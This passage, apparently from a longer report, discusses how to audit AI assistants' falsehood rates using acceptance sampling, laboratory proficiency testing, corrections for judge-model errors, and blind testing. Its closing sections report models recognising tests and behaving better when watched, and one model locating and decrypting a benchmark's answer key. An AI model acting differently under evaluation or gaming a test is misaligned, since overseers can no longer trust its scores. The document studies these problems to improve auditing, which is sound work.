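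Deployed AI models have changed without their users being told. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT without announcing the change, which it expected to be subtle. The new version flattered users and agreed with them noticeably more, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. An assistant that agrees more readily will probably confirm more of its users' mistakes, though neither case gives a falsehood rate for ordinary use.

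A fixed version number does not guarantee a single process either. In August and September 2025, three technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for a different kind of request. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour. If such a fault raised the falsehood rate of the affected answers from 1% to 10%, the overall rate would be 1.07% at first and 2.4% in the worst hour. An auditor who sampled only on the first day would almost certainly miss the fault.

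Users can also change the falsehood rate by asking about different subjects. Suppose that 8% of the assistant's answers about tax are false, and that in February tax makes up 2% of its answers and the overall rate is 1%. If tax makes up 10% of answers in April, the overall rate rises to almost 1.6%, although the model is the same. An auditor who has measured the rate for each subject can recalculate the total from the new mix without checking more answers, provided the questions within each subject have not become harder.

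It would be sensible to end a lot whenever the maker changes the model, the system prompt, the tools or the sources the assistant searches, but a maker that edits its system prompt every day would then need about thirty samples a month. The auditor could reduce this work by putting the same stored questions to the old and new versions and checking the answers that differ in substance. Following Deming's advice on comparing two treatments, the expert should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, because any two versions will differ slightly and a large enough test will always find the difference. If the auditor sets that margin at 0.2 percentage points and the test rules out a larger rise, both versions can stay in one lot.

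### Rejection and rectification

When a factory sorts its rejected lots and replaces the bad items, quality engineers call this rectifying inspection. The average outgoing quality (AOQ) is the average share of nonconforming items left afterwards:

$$\text{AOQ} = p \times P(\text{accept}) \times \frac{N-n}{N}$$

Rejected lots contribute nothing to the total, because inspectors have removed all their bad items. Accepted lots keep the bad items in their unchecked part, which is (N − n)/N of the lot. The formula assumes that inspectors also replace the bad items they find in the samples, that the replacements are good, and that inspectors make no mistakes.

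Suppose a shop orders batches of 10,000 AI-written product descriptions, 3% of which contain a false statement. Under the plan (200, 5), a batch passes 44.3% of the time, so

$$\text{AOQ} = 0.03 \times 0.443 \times \frac{9{,}800}{10{,}000} = 0.013$$

On average, about 130 false descriptions per batch reach the website, instead of 300. This requires the shop to check an average of about 5,660 descriptions per batch. Accepted batches still have about 294 false descriptions each, and the average is lower because rejected batches end up with none.

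If the same frozen model wrote every batch with a constant error rate, sampling amounts to picking batches at random for the full check. According to Barnett, Mood concluded that it therefore makes no sense to inspect the rest of a batch because of what its sample contained. The shop would do better to use Deming's rule and check all the descriptions or none. Rectification is more useful when an occasional batch is much worse than the rest, for example because the model received the wrong product data.

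The replacements also need checking. Barnett distinguishes replacing a bad item with a tested one from replacing it with an untested one from the same process. If the shop asks the same model to rewrite the false descriptions and publishes the results unchecked, some will probably be false again. The failure rate may exceed 3%, because the model has already got these products wrong.

### Answers that people have already read

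For answers that users have already read, the outgoing rate is p. A failed audit also doesn't identify most of the false answers. If the auditor rejects the 2 million answers from March after checking 1,250, checking the rest at half an hour each would take almost a million hours.

The maker can still act on the false answers in the sample. If one of them gives the wrong maximum dose for a painkiller, the maker can use software to search the month's logs for the same claim, then warn everyone who received it. This resembles a product recall for one faulty part. It works best for specific errors that the assistant repeats, and only if the maker has kept the logs and has a way to reach the users. A warning about a dose may also arrive too late to help.

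For future users, the maker can correct the cause of the problem or return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025. A rollback changes the process, so it starts a new lot. The auditor can reuse the earlier version's results only if the system prompt, tools and questions are still similar to what they were when those results were collected.

A company can hold back stored text until it passes the audit, and it can correct a web page after publication. If a page has 1,000 readers a month for two years and the company corrects it after the first month, about 96% of its readers will see the correct version. With an emailed report, the company can issue a correction but cannot change the copies that people have saved or quoted, so an auditor should draw the sample before the reports go out.

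## Proficiency testing and the accuracy of the checkers

All the sampling plans described so far depend on the auditor judging each sampled answer correctly. Regulators of medical laboratories check this kind of accuracy by requiring laboratories to analyse specimens for which an outside programme already holds the answers. A regulator of AI could use the same method to test an assistant, as well as the people and models that check its answers.

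### Five samples, three times a year

The American scheme comes from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). As of January 2020, about 36,000 laboratories had to take part, according to the Federal Register (2022). For most tests, *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires at least five samples per testing event and three events a year. A glucose result counts as correct if it is within 8% or 6 mg/dL of the target value, whichever is greater.

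A laboratory usually needs 80% to pass, or four samples out of five. Some tests that matter for transfusions, such as ABO blood grouping, require 100%. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories* requires a laboratory that fails an event to train its staff, correct the problem and keep a record of these steps for two years. If it fails two events in a row, or two out of three, its performance counts as "unsuccessful" and it can face sanctions. A laboratory that skips an event without an accepted reason scores zero. The same rule would be sensible for an AI maker that refuses an auditor access.

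If a laboratory gets each sample right with probability q, independently of the others, it passes an event with probability

$$q^5 + 5q^4(1-q)$$

The first term covers five correct results and the second covers four.

| Share of samples it gets right | Passes one event | Fails at least two of three events |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | almost never |
| 95% | 97.7% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 91.9% | 1.9% |
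| 80% | 73.7% | 17% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 91% |

A laboratory that gets one result in five wrong therefore has an 83% chance of avoiding an "unsuccessful" grade for a year. On average, it would take about 12 events, or four years, to fail two out of three consecutive events. The test quickly detects a laboratory that is wrong half the time, perhaps because a machine is badly calibrated, but is poor at detecting moderate inaccuracy.

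The scheme is stricter for a laboratory as a whole, because many tests are graded separately, each on its own five samples. If a laboratory runs 20 such tests and has a 90% chance of getting each sample right, it has about a 32% chance of failing at least one test twice in three events, assuming its errors are independent.

None of this helps much with an assistant whose maker declares a falsehood rate of 1%. An assistant that answers 5% of the programme's questions falsely would pass an event 97.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% for one that answers 1% falsely. The 100% pass mark is only a little better, since the assistant with the 5% rate would still pass 77% of the time and the one with the 1% rate 95% of the time.

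One of CLIA's scoring rules penalises added errors even when the main result is right, and it would transfer well to AI-generated text. If a sample contains one harmful organism and the laboratory reports it correctly but also names one that should not be reported, the laboratory scores 50% for that sample. Similarly, an assistant that gives the correct dose of a medicine but invents a side effect should not get full marks.

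### How a programme sets the right answer

ISO's *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (2022), also called ISO 13528, covers several ways to set an assigned value, or correct answer. Most of them have a counterpart for factual claims:

| Basis of the assigned value | In a laboratory programme | For a factual claim |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The programme adds a known amount of a substance | The tester changes a dose in a sound answer |
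| Reference material | A certificate gives the value | The official leaflet gives the maximum dose |
| Expert consensus | Expert laboratories analyse the sample | Specialists judge the claim separately |
| Participant consensus | The programme combines the participants' results | The programme takes the verdict of most of the checkers or models under test |

ISO considers it generally better to set assigned values independently of the participants' results. CLIA relies more on consensus, and defines the correct response as the one given by at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories or by at least 80% of all participants. Since July 2024, microbiology programmes have had to try grading against both referees and participants before leaving a sample ungraded.

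A document can usually settle a claim about a maximum dose or a film's release date, and a vote among experts would add little. There may be no such document for a claim that a certain law reduced crime, and expert consensus is then probably the best method available. Suppose ten specialists judge that claim independently, each with an 80% chance of being right, and the claim is graded only if at least eight agree. They will reach the correct verdict 68% of the time and the wrong one less than once in 10,000 times. The claim will stay ungraded the other 32% of the time. That is acceptable in a proficiency test, because the programme can choose another claim, but an auditor of real answers can't swap one claim for another.

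Participant consensus is a bad choice when the participants are AI models. The calculation for the ten specialists depends on their making different mistakes, but models that learned from similar text may repeat the same popular misconception. The programme would mark the misconception as correct and penalise any model that got it right. Ten fact-checkers who consult the same outdated web page have the same problem.

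### Reading a z-score

For numerical results, a programme can express a laboratory's error as a z-score:

$$z = \frac{x - x_{\text{assigned}}}{\sigma}$$

Here x is the laboratory's result and σ is the standard deviation the programme considers acceptable among competent laboratories. By convention, a z-score beyond 2 in either direction is a reason to look for a cause, and one of 3 or more is a reason for corrective action. If competent laboratories' errors are normally distributed with this standard deviation, about 5% of their z-scores will be beyond 2 and about 0.3% beyond 3.

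Under ISO 13528, σ can be set at one third of the largest permitted error. For an assigned glucose value of 100 mg/dL, CLIA's limit is 8 mg/dL, so σ is 2.67 mg/dL. A result of 106 mg/dL then has a z-score of 2.25, which means the laboratory should investigate, although the result still counts as correct under CLIA.

"True" and "false" are not numbers, so a single verdict has no z-score. But a programme could give several fact-checking teams the same 1,250 answers and calculate a z-score for each team's total of false answers. Suppose a reference panel finds 12 false answers and the programme sets σ at 2. A team that reports 17 has a z-score of 2.5, and one that reports 20 has a z-score of 4. Sampling cannot explain these differences, because every team checked the same answers. The programme should also compare individual verdicts, since a team could report 12 false answers without identifying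 the same 12 as the panel.

### Is the assistant the laboratory, or the fact-checker?

The easiest way to apply proficiency testing to AI is to treat the assistant as the laboratory, as most chatbot tests already do. A programme can then use the same set of verified questions for every assistant on the market, and it can ask more than five questions. Preparing and posting 3,000 vials of blood to each laboratory would be far too expensive, but an assistant can answer 3,000 questions in minutes.

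The difficulty is choosing the questions. CLIA requires glucose samples to cover the range of values laboratories would expect in patients, and that range is well known. Nobody has a comparable range for the questions people might ask an assistant, so the auditor still has to sample real answers.

Alternatively, the laboratory could be the fact-checking team or the judge model (an AI model that grades another model's answers), and the assistant's answers would be the specimens. Doctors rely on a laboratory to measure blood it did not produce, much as the public would rely on an auditor to judge answers that someone else's system wrote. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the standard for organisations that run proficiency tests, covers inspection and other assessment bodies as well as laboratories. ISO 13528 also allows its methods to be used for expert opinions, if the programme can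 compare those opinions objectively with a reference value or a consensus.

This second use seems more valuable for a truthfulness audit, because random sampling already gives the auditor good evidence about the assistant but none about the auditor's own mistakes.

ISO/IEC usually reserves the term "proficiency testing" for tests of the participants, and excludes trials that evaluate a measurement method, because those require laboratories of established competence. New instructions for fact-checkers should likewise be tested with checkers of established competence. If untested checkers disagree, the instructions may be unclear or the checkers may be careless, and the trial cannot distinguish between these causes.

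### The joint tests by AI safety institutes

Government institutes have carried out three exercises that resemble comparisons between laboratories. In the first, reported in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on school maths problems and on a reading test that included unanswerable questions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

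| Institute | Maths problems right, first result | After correction | Reading score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

Singapore's first result put the model's error rate on the problems at 10.1%, almost three times the American figure of 3.6%. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's output and to the way their software extracted the final answer. An auditor working alone would have had no reason to suspect a fault in the software and could have published the 10.1% figure. On the reading test, the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The American team gave the model more detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step, and the model scored 9.4 points higher than it did in the British team's test.

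For the second exercise, in February 2025, the network tested two models in ten languages, with another model as judge. Human annotators then reviewed the judge's verdicts. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. The judge often accepted responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. Annotators also occasionally changed their own verdicts when they saw the same prompt again.

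In the third exercise, in July 2025, models acted as agents that used software tools to complete tasks, and two judge models assessed whether they had behaved safely. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one judge disagreed with humans about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that these rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for the first judge and from 23% to 41% for the second. Both judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin. Some annotators forced a pass-or-fail verdict on unclear cases that others marked as impossible to assess.

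The organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators, after feedback from the previous round. If annotators in that round could see the judge's verdict while forming their own, this may partly explain the round's lower rates of disagreement. Seah and colleagues also caution that the two rounds used different models, risks and languages.

The second and third exercises have a design weakness as proficiency tests, because each institute annotated its own languages. The high figure for Japanese could therefore mean that the judge understands Japanese poorly, that the Japanese annotators were stricter, or both. However, in the third exercise, Australia, Japan and Korea validated Singapore's English annotations. A proper test of the checkers would give all teams the same set of answers, with assigned values that none of them had seen.

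The exercises also judged safety rather than truth, so the 23% disagreement rate cannot serve as an error rate for fact-checking. Their lesson about procedure still applies to fact-checking, though. The network, now called NAAIMES, tells outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to validate judge models against human judgements on a representative sample.

### What checking errors do to a rate of 1%

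Auditing and inspection standards both address errors made by the checker. The PCAOB's standard on audit sampling separates sampling risk, which comes from seeing only part of the records, from nonsampling risk, which covers every other cause of a wrong conclusion. Paragraph .11 gives the example of an auditor who looks at a document and doesn't recognise the misstatement in it. An amended version of that paragraph applies from 15 December 2026. ISO 2859-1:2026 deals with inspection errors in clause 14.

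The PCAOB believes that good planning, supervision and professional practice can make nonsampling risk negligible. This may be reasonable when the auditor is looking for a signature on an invoice. Fact-checking is harder, and when false answers are rare, even a few mistakes by the checkers can distort the result.

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a false answer that the checker accepts, and a false alarm is a sound answer that the checker flags. If p is the true falsehood rate, m the share of false answers missed and a the share of sound answers flagged, the checker will report a rate of

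$$p_{\text{reported}} = p(1-m) + (1-p)a$$

Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers are false, and the checker misses 20% of false answers and flags 1% of sound ones. The reported rate of false answers is then 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.8%. Among the month's 2 million answers, this checker would flag 16,000 false ones, miss 4,000 and flag 19,800 sound ones.

The OC curve then gives the chance of passing at the reported rate of false answers instead of the true rate. Under Z1.4's plan of 1,250 answers with up to 21 false ones allowed, an assistant with a true rate of 1% should pass 99% of the time. With this checker, it passes only 44% of the time, which is unfair to its maker.

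The same checker does much less damage to the result when false answers are common:

| True falsehood rate | Reported rate | Share of flagged answers that are really false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 7% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 45% |
| 5% | 4.95% | 81% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 95% |

False alarms come from the sound answers, which make up almost the whole sample when the true error rate is low. Misses and false alarms cancel out at a true error rate of about 4.8%. The checker overstates the assistant's error rate below that point and understates it above.

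An auditor can remove most of the false alarms by having an expert recheck every flagged answer. A sample of 1,250 would have about 22 flagged answers, which would take 11 hours to recheck at half an hour each. But rechecking them does not find the false answers the checker missed, and those misses help bad assistants pass. If the checker misses 20% of false answers and raises no false alarms, an assistant whose answers are false 2% of the time has a 64% chance of passing instead of 24.5%. Lowering the acceptance number from 21 to 17 reduces that chance to about 29%, and an assistant whose answers are false 1% of the time still has an almost 99% chance of passing.

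Overall agreement with humans is a poor measure of a checker when few answers are false. If 1% of the answers were false, a program that approved every answer would agree with a perfect fact-checker 99% of the time. The auditor needs separate rates for misses and false alarms.

### Correcting the reported rate

If the auditor knows both error rates, solving the equation for p gives the true rate:

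$$\hat{p} = \frac{p_{\text{reported}} - a}{1 - m - a}$$

In the example, this is (0.0179 − 0.01)/0.79, or 1%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to the share of correct answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it for a failure rate, as in the example.

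The auditor has to estimate a and m from answers that humans have also checked, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues derive the variance of the corrected rate. In the notation used here, with n answers that only the judge has seen, n_s sound answers and n_f false ones that humans have checked, it is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p_{\text{reported}}(1-p_{\text{reported}})}{n} + (1-\hat p)^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n_s} + \hat p^{\,2}\,\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n_f}}{(1-m-a)^2}$$

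With a fast judge model, n can be so large that the first term disappears. The second term, the uncertainty about false alarms, remains because it depends on human checking, and its weight is close to 1 when false answers are rare. Suppose the judge assesses all 2 million answers and humans have measured its error rates on 1,000 sound answers and 100 false ones. The corrected rate is then 1%, give or take about 0.8 percentage points.

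If the humans had instead checked 1,100 answers drawn at random from the month, they could have estimated the rate to within about 0.6 points without a judge. When the judge misses 20% of unsound answers, the corrected estimate is more precise than this only if the judge flags less than about 0.6% of sound ones.

The auditor can do better by combining both sources. Under a method called prediction-powered inference, the auditor starts with the share of false answers that humans found in the random sample, h, and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts:

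$$\hat{p} = h + \lambda\,(j_{\text{all}} - j_{\text{sample}})$$

Here j is the share of answers the judge flagged, calculated once for all the answers and once for the sample. If the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of all the answers, the sample probably contained an unusually high share of false answers, so the estimate comes down a little. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the humans', and is about 0.44 in this example. The same 1,100 human checks then give a margin of about 0.5 points. This gain is useful, but the judge's 2 million verdicts have replaced only about a third of the human work.

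### Can an auditor reuse a judge's error rates?

Measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every assistant would save a lot of money. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when the share of correct answers changes, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. They also show that other methods, including prediction-powered inference, can become biased when the human-checked answers come from a different mix than the answers under test.

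*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that this proviso often fails. The paper measures judges by Youden's J, which is 1 − m − a, the denominator of the correction. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology exam questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. In one comparison, Fiedler found that using shared error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

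Much smaller changes can spoil an audit of rare falsehoods. Suppose an auditor measures the judge's false-alarm rate at 1%, and the maker then releases a model whose longer answers cause the judge to flag 2% of sound ones. If the true falsehood rate is still 1%, the judge will flag 2.8% of answers. The auditor, applying the old correction, will estimate a falsehood rate of 2.3% and announce that it has more than doubled. Auditors should therefore retest the judge, as well as start a new lot, when the model changes.

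An auditor with access to the logs can avoid much of this difficulty by drawing a new random sample for human checking each month. Prediction-powered inference then works well, because the human-checked answers come from the same population as the unchecked ones.

### How accurate the checkers are

Some judge models perform well on narrow tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others, giving a miss rate of 12.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. A fact-checker with those error rates would report a true falsehood rate of 1% as 4%. Because the test included only 94 dissimilar pairs, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, which is far too wide a range for correcting the reported figure when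 the true rate is 1%.

Other judges do much worse. Fiedler's best result was a J of 0.67 on maths questions, which means the judge's two error rates added up to 33 percentage points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions and detected only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. For one batch it reported a failure rate of 0%. According to the paper, such a result puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. Even if an auditor knew that a judge caught exactly 20% of false answers, a sample of 1,250 answers with none flagged would be compatible, at a 5% risk, with a true rate of up to 1.2%.

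Human fact-checkers are harder to assess because researchers usually treat their verdicts as the truth. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that humans agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. The joint exercises suggest that this assumption is too optimistic, but the disagreement rates in those exercises don't show how often the humans were wrong.

An auditor can estimate how many false answers human checkers miss by giving the same answers to two checkers who work separately. Suppose each finds 10 false answers, 8 of which both found, and an expert confirms all 12. The second checker found 8 of the first one's 10, which suggests that each finds about 80% of the false answers. The total would then be about 12.5, compared with the 12 they found. The true total could be higher, since both checkers may miss a well-disguised falsehood.

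### A proficiency test for fact-checkers

The size of a test for checkers can be calculated in the same way as a zero-failure sample. A checker must pass 598 sound answers without a false alarm to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.5% or more at a 5% risk. Ruling out a miss rate of 20% or more at the same risk takes only 14 false answers, all of which the checker must catch. A good test therefore consists mostly of sound answers. A test of five specimens, as in CLIA, would provide almost no information about false alarms.

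This also qualifies the advice from NAAIMES to use a representative sample. If 1% of answers are false, 600 representative answers contain about six false ones, and a judge that caught all six could still miss up to 39% of false answers. The tester should add false answers, either real ones from earlier audits or correct answers altered to be false. The assigned values of altered answers are certain, but these answers may be easier to spot than an assistant's own mistakes.

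Checking 612 answers takes about 300 hours at half an hour each, which is a lot to ask of every fact-checker. A judge model can check them in under an hour, so it could be given a new test whenever the judge or the assistant changes. For people, it may be more practical to build the record gradually by mixing a few test answers into each month's work. This works only if the checkers can't tell which answers are tests.

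CLIA's rules for people who read cervical smears are a useful model for what to do when a checker fails a test. Each person is tested on 10 slides every year, and anyone who scores below 90% must take a second test (eCFR). Anyone who fails again receives training, and the laboratory re-examines every slide they read until they pass a 20-slide test. If they fail that test, they must stop reading slides and complete at least 35 hours of further education before trying again. An audit firm could treat its fact-checkers similarly and have a colleague recheck the verdicts of anyone who fails twice. It could also withdraw a judge model that fails from audits until a corrected version passes.

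## Tests that the tested party can recognise

Acceptance sampling treats the sampled items as typical of the rest, which relies on an item such as a bolt staying the same when an inspector picks it. People who read cervical smears, however, know which slides belong to CLIA's yearly test and may study them more carefully than patients' slides. An AI assistant may likewise recognise a test question and answer it differently from an ordinary one.

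### How open tests flatter a laboratory

In an open proficiency test, the laboratory knows which samples are test samples but not the right answers. In a blind test, the samples are disguised as ordinary work. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which open tests can overstate a laboratory's accuracy.

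The laboratory might measure a test sample several times and report the average, although it measures a patient's sample only once. Suppose its single glucose readings are normally distributed around a true value of 100 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL. About 11% of single readings will be off by more than the 8 mg/dL that CLIA allows. Averaging four readings halves the standard deviation, so only about 0.1% of the averages will be off by more than that.

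Staff may also take more care with samples they know are tests. Tkachenko and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence of laboratories that stop their other work to recalibrate instruments, clean equipment and retrain people before analysing test samples. If a laboratory knows how many copies of each sample the programme has sent, it can also group similar results and spot any that don't fit.

The samples may be too easy. Forensic laboratories buy many of their tests from commercial providers. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that the president of one major provider acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. Error rates on its firearms tests are generally 1% or less. In 2023, however, it asked examiners whether any of four bullets came from a particular gun, when none of them had. One bullet was easy to rule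 out because it came from a different type of gun. For the other three, 19% of the responses were false matches. Some examiners had assumed that the test must contain a match, so knowing that they are being tested can also cause examiners to make errors.

An AI maker could use the same methods to improve a score. If an assistant answers a question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from five attempts is correct 99% of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model often repeats the same mistake.

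### The same samples, open and disguised

The clearest comparison of open and disguised tests comes from blood lead testing. In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) sent samples to up to 42 certified laboratories through an ordinary open programme. They also sent samples from the same pools of blood disguised as patients' specimens. The laboratories got 4.5% of the open results and 17.7% of the disguised ones wrong by CLIA's criteria.

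In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on open and disguised samples. Seven passed the open test overall but would have failed on the disguised samples. Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences too small to matter clinically. Such differences would be harder to dismiss in a truthfulness audit, because the error rate is its main result. If an assistant that gives two million answers a month answered 1% of recognised test questions and 4% of ordinary questions falsely, an open test would underestimate its false answers by 60,000 a month.

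A smaller study supports the same conclusion. In EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001), twelve customers of laboratories that test dust and paint for lead hid test samples in their usual batches. The laboratories had all reported acceptable results for the same materials in a round they knew was a test, but 29 of the results from the hidden samples, about 11%, fell outside that round's limits.

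This evidence is weaker than the blood study's because the open round produced only 31 results for these laboratories. If each result had an independent 11% chance of failing, all 31 would pass about 3% of the time. But the failures were concentrated in a few laboratories, which makes an open round with no failures less surprising. Some of the extreme results were reporting mistakes rather than bad measurements, though a customer would still have relied on them.

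EPA also found it difficult to disguise its test samples. Its paint samples were a fine powder, but real samples are usually chips with bits of wall attached, so the customers had to describe the powder as dust contaminated by paint, or as paint removed from brick or concrete.

### The blind programme in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, has run blind tests since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it disguises them. A quality division, separate from the laboratory sections, invents a suspect with a name from a fake-name website and an address from an online map. It obtains a genuine police case number and packages the evidence as the police would. Officers let the division submit requests in their names, and it tells them afterwards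 in case an analyst calls with a question.

Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the division submitted 973 cases, and the laboratory completed 901. Forty of these were second opinions that the examiners knew to be part of the programme, which leaves 861 that were meant to be secret. Analysts recognised 51 of them, or about 6%:

| Section | Cases completed | Recognised as tests |
|---|---|---|
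| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| Biology, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 |

Staff recognised tests from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality division began to write messily or with the other hand. Several blood kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. One analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody using it would have held it, and an examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. The laboratory gives staff a gift card for spotting a test and explaining how they did so, and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess. It uses the explanations to disguise tests better, though Hundl and colleagues admit that the reward also made analysts more alert to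 them.

The laboratory judged all 861 completed cases satisfactory. If none contained an error, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.35% at a 5% risk, but "satisfactory" covered more than correct answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) follows the firearms section to 2021. Examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled one out, but they called 106 of 143 non-matching pairs and 119 of 386 matching pairs inconclusive. Some of this evidence was deliberately poor, so caution was often reasonable. A blind test of an assistant would also have to report its refusals, because an assistant can avoid errors by declining to answer.

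Materials for the toxicology tests cost about $29,000 in 2018, compared with less than $2,000 for open tests bought from outside. Materials for most other sections cost very little. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

In truthfulness auditing, the Houston programme would apply most directly to testing fact-checkers. The laboratory aims for blind cases to equal 5% of its normal work. At that rate, a team that checks 1,250 answers a month would receive about 63 disguised test answers each month. It would complete the 612-answer test described earlier in about ten months, without knowing which answers belonged to the test.

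### CLIA's rules on handling and referral

American law regulates how laboratories treat samples they know are tests. Under the U.S. Code's *42 USC 263a*, a certified laboratory must agree to treat test samples like the specimens it receives in the ordinary course of business. *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral*, a guide from CMS, the agency that runs CLIA, explains that the usual staff must analyse them on the usual equipment, at the same time as patients' specimens and the same number of times. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR 493.801* (1992), the analyst and the laboratory director must both sign a statement that the samples were handled this way, and the laboratory must keep the statement for at least two years.

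A laboratory must never send a test sample to another laboratory, even if it would send a patient's specimen there for confirmation. It also must not discuss its results with other laboratories before the deadline. A laboratory that breaks the referral rule can lose its certificate, and its owner can be barred from operating any laboratory for two years. Until Congress amended the sanctions in 2012, even an unintentional referral automatically led to revocation for at least a year (Congressional Record, 2012). CMS still revokes the certificate for at least a year in the worst cases, such as when a laboratory reports another's results as its own, according to G2 Intelligence's *CMS Divides PT Sanctions into 3 Categories Limits Reach of Ban*.

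These rules make deliberate cheating risky, but it is much harder to prove that a laboratory took extra care with a sample than that it sent the sample to another laboratory. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories made special efforts with open samples.

An AI maker could sign a similar statement. It would confirm that the tested assistant had the same model version, system prompt, tools and effort setting as the one users get, and that it answered each question once. The ban on referral would need changing, because an assistant that normally passes hard questions to a stronger model should do the same in the test, since users receive those answers too. The statement would cover only the maker's conduct, so a maker could truthfully say it had treated the test like ordinary traffic even if the model had recognised the questions.

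### Items the client did not choose

Financial auditors avoid much of this difficulty by selecting the items themselves, usually after the transactions are complete. A manager who forgot to approve a payment in February can't properly approve it once the auditor asks for the record in November, and backdating the signature would be fraud. The PCAOB also expects auditors to vary their procedures from year to year, for example by making unannounced visits.

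The client still knows that an audit will happen, so it may work more carefully all year. This does not bias the sample, because the unsampled payments improve too.

### When a model recognises a test

Language models can often tell tests from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 noted that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

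A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test, and it generally behaved unusually well afterwards, according to Anthropic's September 2025 system card. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some tests. OpenAI and the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research also reported in 2025 that their models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test, and that the link was causal.

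Those experiments concerned deception and other misconduct, and they don't show how much recognising a test would lower a model's rate of false statements. Recognising a test won't give a model a fact it lacks, but the model could search longer, check its sources again or decline to answer, much as a laboratory can recalibrate its instruments.

In March 2026, Anthropic described a more direct effect on factual answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two questions, the model suspected it was being tested, identified the test, and found and decrypted the answer key. Two questions hardly affect the score, but this method would not help users with their own questions, which have no answer key.

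### When the maker prepares for a test

A developer can raise a model's test score even if the model doesn't recognise the test. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. That version ranked second, but the one Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd when the site added it. A laboratory regulated under CLIA would be doing the same if it ran its test samples on a different instrument from the one it used for patients.

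A regulator can require a maker to submit the version of the model that the public uses, and punish it for a false statement about what it submitted. Punishing the maker seems unfair if the model learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it, though the maker should have to disclose any sign of this it finds. The published score would be too good in either case, so the auditor also needs a method that works whatever the cause.

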